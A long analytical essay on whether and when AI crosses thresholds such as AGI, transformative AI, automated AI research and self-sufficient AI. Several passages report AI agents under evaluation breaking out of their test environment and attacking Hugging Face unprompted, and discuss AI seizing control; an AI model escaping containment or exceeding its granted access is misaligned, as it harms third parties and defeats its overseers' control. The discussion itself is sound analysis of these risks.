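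Philosophers objected to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* in the comments. Daniel Story noticed that the article starts from AI that can do almost every cognitive task a person can, but later dismisses a demand for physical skills as bias towards humans. Will Conner thought it dealt too quickly with the idea that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing one's own goals. The article's reply was that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. Even if that is right, such an oracle could not do most jobs. So if Chen and colleagues are correct, AI can reach AGI in their sense well before it meets OpenAI's economic definition.

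The dispute resumed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it no longer triggered anything in a contract. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said simply that AGI had arrived.

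The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. The society found no generally accepted test to apply. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 57.9% on one of the coding tests. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because one test may be harder than another.

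ARC-AGI-3 tests a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, which is closer to Chollet's definition. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. So whether an AI system has passed a threshold can depend on the software around the model as well as on the model.

People who helped to create the field disagree just as much. George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, finds that Astra still lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. Much of their disagreement is about which ability matters.

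Toner recommends that anyone who expects AI to change the world abruptly should name the milestone that they think will cause the change. She offers four:

- Fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI, which would not need people for energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore dispense with them.
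- AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration for some other reason, which should change how people treat it.

Each AI milestone has its own consequences, and none logically requires the others. AI could do all AI research while people still built its power stations, or it could be conscious but bad at most jobs. This is a better argument for several thresholds than the disagreement over AGI.

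### Ord's cloud

Ord thinks vague terms such as AGI are still useful. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he imagines hikers looking up at a mountain that rises through the clouds. From the ground, "inside the cloud" and "above the cloud" are clear enough to plan with, so the hikers bring ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view. As they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered the cloud. In this analogy, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. Ord sets a higher bar for AGI than the *Nature* article does, but he agrees that people can already debate whether current AI is AGI.

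Toner also calls AGI a fuzzy cloud and agrees that the term was useful when AGI was still far off. She thinks it is time to drop the term, while Ord would keep it and specify which version he means.

Ord's comparison to hikers passing through a single cloud shows that a threshold can be real without being sharp, but it doesn't show that there is only one. If AI became able to do research in one decade and most other work in the next, there would be two thresholds, and a better definition of "transformative AI" would not merge them.

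Ord's threshold for transformative AI combines changes that could happen years apart. He wants to forecast when AI changes civilisation, and his examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He treats these as roughly the same point, although they concern politics, the economy and technology. This is reasonable for his purpose, because his 80% range for transformative AI is three to 100 years, and a few years between the examples hardly matter within a range that wide. Those years will matter much more as AI gets closer to meeting the first of the examples.

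### Two transitions in each field

In 2023, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar proposed dividing the history of each field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though it may help a little. In the team period, people and AI have different strengths, so teams of both outperform either alone. In the AI period, people add nothing or make the result worse. Each field can therefore have two transitions, although some may never reach the AI period and others may skip the team period.

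Chess has been through all three periods. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That was in the middle of the team period, so it marks neither transition, although many people remember it as the year machines took over the game. In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, against a field that included grandmasters with computers of their own. Today, a person who overrules a top chess program will usually make its play worse.

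Kulveit and Hadshar thought in 2023 that programming was arguably in its team period, and it probably still is. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test in which AI can spend weeks rebuilding existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long, from scratch and without help. The best model scored 56%. Copying a program is also easier to specify than most programming tasks, since the original shows what the copy should do. METR reports that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. Goertzel says that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself but lets him get more done, as one would expect in a team period.

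Mathematics seems to have gone further. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model produced the proof and Astra then formalised and checked it. Mathematics may be entering its AI period in proving clearly stated claims, but not in choosing which questions are worth asking.

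Chess gives reason for some caution about both fields. Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine could beat the best human player, but not that the player could no longer help a machine play better. Detecting that second transition would require comparing AI working alone with AI working alongside an expert, which the benchmark scores above don't do.

The three periods also help explain why experts disagree about which threshold is decisive. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that people tend to choose the transition in their own field. A scientist easily sees how automated research would affect everything else, but automated persuasion could also change which research people are willing to do or fund.

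The number of thresholds depends on how finely one divides the fields, which is a weakness of the scheme. Mathematics has two transitions if it counts as one field and four if proving theorems and choosing questions count as separate fields. Kulveit and Hadshar admit that they may not have chosen the right level of detail. If someone divided the fields finely enough, the transitions would look like gradual change.

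### The end of the Middle Ages

Historians have long had to put dates on changes that happened in several areas of life. A commenter on Ord's essay suggested that people might date transformative AI in a similar way, and listed four events that historians use to mark the end of the Middle Ages:

| Year | Event | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1453 | Fall of Constantinople | Political |
| 1455 | Gutenberg Bible | Technological |
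| 1492 | Columbus's first voyage | Political and economic |
| 1517 | Luther's 95 theses | Cultural |

The average is 1479, or about 1480. That is a sensible rough date, but nothing on the list happened within 12 years of it. Someone who prepared for "the end of the Middle Ages" in 1480 would have been 27 years late for the fall of Constantinople and 37 years early for Luther. The average also leaves out how one change helped another, since printing spread Luther's ideas. It also depends on which events are included, and falls to 1467 without Luther.

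In *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun describes a similar problem with how people talk about climate change. There are several regional tipping points, and scientists can't say exactly where they are, but people often speak of 1.5°C of warming as the point at which runaway change begins.

The historical example is weaker evidence that AI will have several thresholds. Historians choose their events afterwards, knowing what followed, and they could have chosen others. For the end of the Middle Ages, they usually choose 1453 or 1492, according to The Week's *The misleading myth of the 'Middle Ages'*. *Periodization*, a historian's defence of dividing the past into periods, begins with Jacques Le Goff's warning that doing so is never "a neutral or innocent act". A list of four dates shows that a large change can be spread over decades, but the person who made the list chose how many dates to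 include.

### One general ability

These gaps would matter much less if AI's performance in every field depended on one general ability. Anything that improved that ability would improve performance in all fields, and AI might surpass people in one field only months after another.

Benchmark scores give some support to the idea that an AI model that is strong in one area tends to be strong in others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found that one factor dominated the answers of 29 models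 even on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that covers many academic subjects. The sample was too small to rule out weaker subject-specific abilities, which *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) did find in a minority of subjects.

The correlations arise partly because the models were released years apart. Epoch AI points out that older models do worse than newer ones on almost any task. More importantly, the correlations compare models with one another, not with people. Children's height, vocabulary and running speed rise together between the ages of three and 15, but they don't reach adult levels at the same age. Similarly, AI could improve at every task together and still surpass people at different times on different tasks.

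Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. A smaller second pattern in the data slightly favours the contingent explanation. Claude models, which Anthropic had built to be good at programming and acting as agents, were relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent explanation.

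One useful test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that nobody had trained models to perform. If scores on it closely followed general ability, the deep explanation would look more plausible, especially if this held among models released at about the same time. But outsiders don't know what developers put in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills models haven't been trained on.

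The gaps could also shrink in a contingent world. Automated researchers might do the separate work for each skill much faster than people can, and Toner accepts that they might smooth out the jaggedness. By the formula above, a fiftyfold gap lasts almost two years if both abilities double every four months, but less than six months if both double every month. But if AI improves faster only at the skills used in AI research, the gaps will grow.

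Researchers could test whether the thresholds are converging by measuring the lag between fields at successive levels of difficulty. Suppose AI learned to do hour-long computer tasks two years after hour-long programming tasks, but day-long computer tasks only three months after day-long programming tasks. That would be good evidence of convergence in ability, though employers, governments and the public might still respond to the thresholds years apart.

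## Might there be no threshold at all?

There may be no decisive level of AI ability if employers, governments and the public each respond to AI at their own pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, and have developed it in a newsletter of the same name. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean small. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, which they call their median outcome, though they don't give probabilities.

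*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that no level of AI ability will lead to sudden effects. It says that businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced that it had built AGI.

### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology affects the world through several stages, each with its own speed limit. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

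| Stage | Example in AI | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Ideas, data and computing power |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Making a general ability reliable at a particular job |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Learning new skills and habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changing organisations, laws and professional rules |

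Faster invention doesn't remove the later limits. In their September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology. The downsides of not modernising it are obvious, but modernising it requires many institutions to act together.

The stages also affect one another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers depend on what they learn from real use, so slow adoption can also slow invention. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory.

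A new model's performance is therefore not evidence for or against their view. They made this point themselves when interest in the essay rose after the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5. Testing the view requires measuring how quickly people and organisations change what they do.

### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. Capability belongs to the AI system, but power depends on what people allow the system to do. They illustrate this with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that someone has to grant.

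Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same distinction to OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, and they think people shouldn't and won't. They therefore regard the definition as a description of the world, and no laboratory test of a model could confirm that it has been met. Karnofsky's jobs condition has a similar problem. It concerns what AI *could* do, but they argue that nobody will know whether AI could do most jobs until it has spread through the economy.

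They conclude that there is no point in AI development after which people can't stay in control. In their view, people can still restrict AI systems' power however capable the systems become, and companies have strong commercial reasons to do so.

This argument is weaker where a system can take power that nobody granted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). People had designed that environment and could have designed a stronger one, so the distinction between capability and power still holds. But how strong the environment must be depends on how capable the system is, so capability and power are less separate than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

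### The atomic bomb comparison

AI companies often treat AGI as the Manhattan Project treated the atomic bomb, as a goal that changes everything once someone reaches it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bomb suited that role because its explosion left no doubt that it worked, and because it had an immediate effect, helping to end the Second World War quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither property. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much better version of o3 that could find anything online and run any program. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine. It might meet several definitions of AGI, but they think it would still fail at many ordinary jobs.

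The first country to build AGI would not necessarily keep its lead, either. Enriched uranium for a nuclear bomb is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that leading Chinese companies were at most six to 12 months behind American ones. They argued that the advantage would go to the country that used AI most widely. On the podcast Capitalisn't, Narayanan called talk of a Manhattan Project for AGI "deeply misguided".

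The comparison is a good argument against treating AGI as a threshold, since AGI is too vague for anyone to observe, but it is weaker against a specific ability such as fully automated AI research. A company could notice that its research no longer needed people, and the effect on its next model might be almost immediate.

### Transformation as a process

Some people think transformative AI is a process that has already begun. On this view, its start and end will be clear only in hindsight, and the last few workers would lose their jobs to AI near the end of the process.

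The Industrial Revolution gives this idea some support. Narayanan and Kapoor note that its annual growth averaged less than 3% and was remarkable for how long it lasted. An economy that grows by 3% a year is about 19 times as large after a century. AI could therefore fully meet Karnofsky's standard without any one year standing out.

Slow change can still have a tipping point, as the collapse of an ice sheet does. If AI's effects are gradual, people will have time to notice them but may be unable to reverse them.

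### How fast is AI spreading?

ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months of its launch in November 2022. Two years later, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concluded that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual charts of user growth make ChatGPT's rise look more impressive than it was, because the comparison is with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with Netflix, which launched with a limited catalogue and required a subscription. They also point out that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Growth later sped up, though, and OpenAI announced 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

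Surveys allow a fairer comparison. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39.5% of working-age Americans used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer 20% after three. At work, though, AI was spreading only about as fast as the personal computer had.

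Electricity took much longer. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. According to the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, and it took roughly two more decades to reach half. These figures are shares of machine power, so they aren't directly comparable to the survey figures. Many factories at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor.

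AI can spread in the same shallow way. About 40% of American adults use generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involve it, according to Narayanan's slides. Narayanan told O'Reilly that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users chose them on a given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

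Some of these barriers can fall quickly. After GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason at length, use of the feature rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly count this as a success for product development, but it also means that a year of slow adoption doesn't show that the next year will be slow.

Businesses have adopted AI unevenly. In August 2025, 9.7% of American companies used AI to produce goods or services, up from 3.7% two years earlier, according to Census Bureau data in Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report. About one in four companies in the information sector used it, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants.

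AI companies' revenue has grown a lot since then, so business use almost certainly has too. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of November 2026. This is a twelvefold increase, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Revenue is better evidence of serious use than a count of users, because few customers pay that much for something they rarely use. Growth this fast is hard to reconcile with the idea that diffusion must be slow at every stage.

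But revenue of $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of the size of the American economy. If it grew twelvefold in each of the next two years, it would reach about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of that economy today. So either growth slows a great deal or AI's spread stops being gradual. Quarterly growth has already begun to slow, from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, although 47% a quarter would still mean almost a fivefold increase in a year.

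Revenue also doesn't show whether customers have reorganised their work. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025) argues that many projects stall because companies add AI to existing routines without changing how they make decisions or who is accountable for mistakes. Anthropic's staff have changed their routines much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people writing code and documents by hand in 2021–2023, and agents writing and editing whole files by 2025–2026. Anthropic isn't typical, since it is a young software company that makes the agents, but its experience suggests that reorganisation can take a few years in some places and decades in others.

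### What gradual spread rules out

If these limits hold, AI will not transform the whole economy in a year or two. Thousands of companies would first have to redesign their work, and regulators, courts and professions would have to let them. The fast growth in revenue is consistent with this, because sales to the most eager customers can rise quickly while most of the economy changes slowly.

The limits might not hold if AI could itself do the work of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that agents could be "drop-in replacements" for workers without careful testing or integration. If such agents did exist, they could build the products, connect them to a company's systems and train its staff. New companies designed around AI could also take customers from old ones that never reorganised. Clinical trials and changes in the law would still take time, so sectors that depend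 on them would probably lag.

Gradual change in the whole economy doesn't rule out tipping points within it. Suppose an economy has 20 equally large industries, and one of them switches to AI every two years. Each switch takes only a few months, because companies that delay lose their customers. Nationally, AI's share would climb by 5 percentage points every two years for four decades, but people in each industry would experience a sudden upheaval. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for something like this, since they expect useful products that automate most tasks to reach different sectors at vastly different times. In their guide, they plan to track when AI agents cross "capability thresholds" for transformative effects in particular domains, which they consider necessary but not always sufficient for those effects. Their disagreement with people who expect several thresholds is therefore smaller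 than the title *AGI is not a milestone* suggests.

Some effects of AI need very little diffusion. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thought its dangers were abnormal because risky new abilities can emerge that even developers don't expect. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They said their case on misuse rests on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. It had never relied on slow diffusion. AI-enabled cyberattacks could therefore cross a dangerous threshold while most offices still use AI for tasks like summarising meetings.

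Governments fall somewhere in between. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* event argued that putting a model to work in an army or a ministry also involves significant friction, so having the best model in a laboratory isn't enough. But a state needs to reorganise only a few institutions to change the balance of power, far fewer than would have to be reorganised to raise an economy's productivity.

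### Self-improvement and the authors' position in 2026

Slow diffusion also does little to hold back an AI company that uses its own systems for research, because the company doesn't have to wait for others to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed this possibility in their original essay. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they doubted that research could accelerate without limit, but accepted that they might be wrong, that the result could include "some discontinuities in impact", and that early warning was important. In a footnote to their September 2025 guide, they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

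In 2026 they began to measure it. In April they introduced CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks as an early warning of abilities that may soon be widespread. In July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing power and six days. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected the agents' work.

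*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the newsletter's account of the experiment, describes how the agents failed. They proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half their budget for AI services unspent. When automated reviews found problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else.

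The experiment is good evidence about how those agents failed but weak evidence about how long the failures will last. It covered two papers, the reviewers knew AI had written the submissions, and the agents used models released before GPT-6 Astra. Kapoor and Narayanan call the findings tentative and plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, lists four research directions. The first is measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, a subject they had previously left to a footnote. The three founders expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they call for "dramatic institutional change". They still hold their central claim that human and organisational change will limit the pace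 of transformation more than AI's abilities will.

Even if AI learns to do open-ended research, they expect other bottlenecks to matter, and they invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *p* of the research process *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

They say that even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI would bring only a small gain if many bottlenecks remained. The size of the gain depends on *p*, the share of research time those parts take up. If *p* is 50%, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. At 90% it goes about nine times as fast, and at 99%, about 50 times.

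## Which technological thresholds matter, and which have been crossed?

How much AI can speed up research depends partly on how much of the work still needs people. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, tests this by asking what would happen if everyone in a field stopped work. She wanted exact milestones because, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the number of years they forecast.

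### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers lost their tractors and other machines. If the people disappeared, yields would fall by 100%, because the machines can't work alone.

Cotra defines three levels of automation and applies them to two fields, AI research and AI production. AI production covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Let *T* be a field's output with people and machines together, *H* its output if only the people remained, and *A* its output if only the machines remained.

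| Level | Condition | AI research | AI production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | *A* > 0 | AI alone would make some progress, however slowly | AI and robots alone would make some chips and power, however badly |
| Parity | *A* > *H* | Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people | Losing the AI and robots would cut output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | *A* > *T* | Progress would speed up if the people left | Output would rise if the people left |

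At parity, people may still be better at many important tasks. Chess has reached supremacy, since adding a human partner raises the cost without improving play. Cotra earlier defined "full automation of AI R&D" as the point at which the leading company could fire its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, which means *A* is more than three quarters of *T*. She places this point somewhat past parity and calls the 25% figure pretty arbitrary.

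Cotra expects research and production to set the pace for all other fields. Automated research would produce systems that learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and operating robots, from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then determine how many such systems and robots there were. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that production takes such a wide range of physical skills that supremacy there would imply supremacy at any physical goal whose success an outsider could check. That leaves out work that customers want, or the law requires, a person to do, so progress in the two fields may determine how soon machines can do a job but not how soon people let them do it.

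In April 2026, Cotra thought AI was very close to research adequacy. She expected it within a couple of years and wouldn't have been shocked if it had already happened. Parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, around 2031. The three production milestones would come after that, at a pace that depended mainly on how fast companies could build robots and deploy AI widely enough. Research adequacy would be easy to miss, because no company would hand its research to AI that could only just do it.

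### Self-sufficient AI

Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population, together with its chips, robots and power supply, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every person suddenly died.

Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to use robots to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. They could make some extra copies of themselves by shrinking their own software. To grow further, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. In the longer term, they would have to replace materials that ran short and invent new technology.

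Self-sufficiency is similar to production adequacy, but it also has to last, and it depends on how widely AI is deployed as well as what it can do. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them all, the AI might not have enough robots in place to survive without people. Cotra doubts this would delay the milestone for long, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to.

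She thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. She chose this milestone partly because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. But she accepted that AI might seize control while still relying on people for physical work, so a takeover could come earlier.

### Lee's objections

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots.

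Lee argues that robots can dance but still struggle to pick something up without crushing it, because human hands have far better touch and control. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI that controls the robots, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

Lee's point about repairs is harder to answer with better AI. A human body can work for decades, but a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and break after a few days. Six years earlier, he had visited a company that made sidewalk delivery robots and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major hardware breakthrough. But lunch delivery has low margins, and the incentive to automate chip production is much stronger.

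He also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, which is usually cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. This approach would produce enormous output without reaching adequacy, since someone would still have to be at the mine in Chile when the machine jammed.

Lee's last objection is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never write down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this know-how because it is valuable, and that future systems will be much better at learning by trial and error. Her reply is persuasive if people automate the factories while the experts are still there, but it is weaker for the thousands of less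 profitable suppliers the factories depend on.

Lee and Cotra agree on more than their dates suggest. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society, through people wearing cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could replace those people. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots and a few thousand people would be enough.

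### How much AI research does AI do?

Nobody has measured how much AI research could continue without people. The best evidence is the ratio of progress with AI's help to progress before AI helped much, which is roughly *T* divided by *H*.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the METR staff. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure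 fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

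Anthropic's own threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. By November, Anthropic had warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed it. The uncertainty ranges from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say exactly when progress passed 2, and an increase from 1.97 to 2 would change nothing in the laboratory.

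Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra shows in three steps:

- Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If software supplied between half and two thirds of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to between two and three times because the inputs are uncertain.
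- If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so several months later the necessary gain is larger, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. This matches Cotra's estimate and gives it some support, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and other reasonable assumptions would give quite different answers.

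A twofold speed-up also doesn't establish parity. Suppose people and AI together make 100 units of progress a month, and people alone would make 50. AI has reached parity only if it would make more than 50 alone. AI could double the pace of research when working with people and still make no progress without them. In April, Cotra thought teams of agents would probably get stuck within weeks.

### Long tasks and poor judgement

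Measures of task length suggest why agents might get stuck. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, had the same success rate on tasks that take about 12 hours. The 95% interval for the newer model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it.

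Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests that November. Some of the new tasks were much longer, and some called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and considered useless. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

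Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 account by a researcher at the AI safety organisation, shows the gap just as clearly. With an hour or two of initial instructions and occasional reminders from him, agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on large software projects, because they could write tests for their own code and keep fixing whatever failed. On a hard AI research task, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue. He put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about twice his earlier figure.

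AI research may therefore have reached adequacy by late 2026, but there is no good evidence that it has reached parity. Some forecasters expect parity very soon. In response to METR's findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones, which is nearly the same as Cotra's parity.

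Their date depends heavily on how fast AI's judgement improves. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted their model by separating two research skills. One is predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, which researchers can check fairly quickly. The other is telling whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which they often can't. AI that surpasses top experts arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve equally fast, but in February 2029 if the second improves a sixth as fast. The numbers are guesses, but METR's failed evaluation designs suggest that the slower version is worth taking seriously.

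### Mathematics and computer security

AI may be further along Cotra's scale in some fields where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI says one of its internal models produced the Navier–Stokes proof it disclosed in September. If people did little to steer the model, AI is past adequacy at proving clearly stated claims. Parity is harder to establish because it would require comparing AI working alone with mathematicians working alone.

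The researcher at Redwood Research had agents look for and exploit weaknesses in fairly well-protected computer systems. He found that AI was quite good at this without human help, partly because of its broad knowledge of computer security, but he kept the exact results private. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. AI is therefore probably past adequacy at breaking into computer systems, but neither case compares AI alone with security experts alone.

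### Robots

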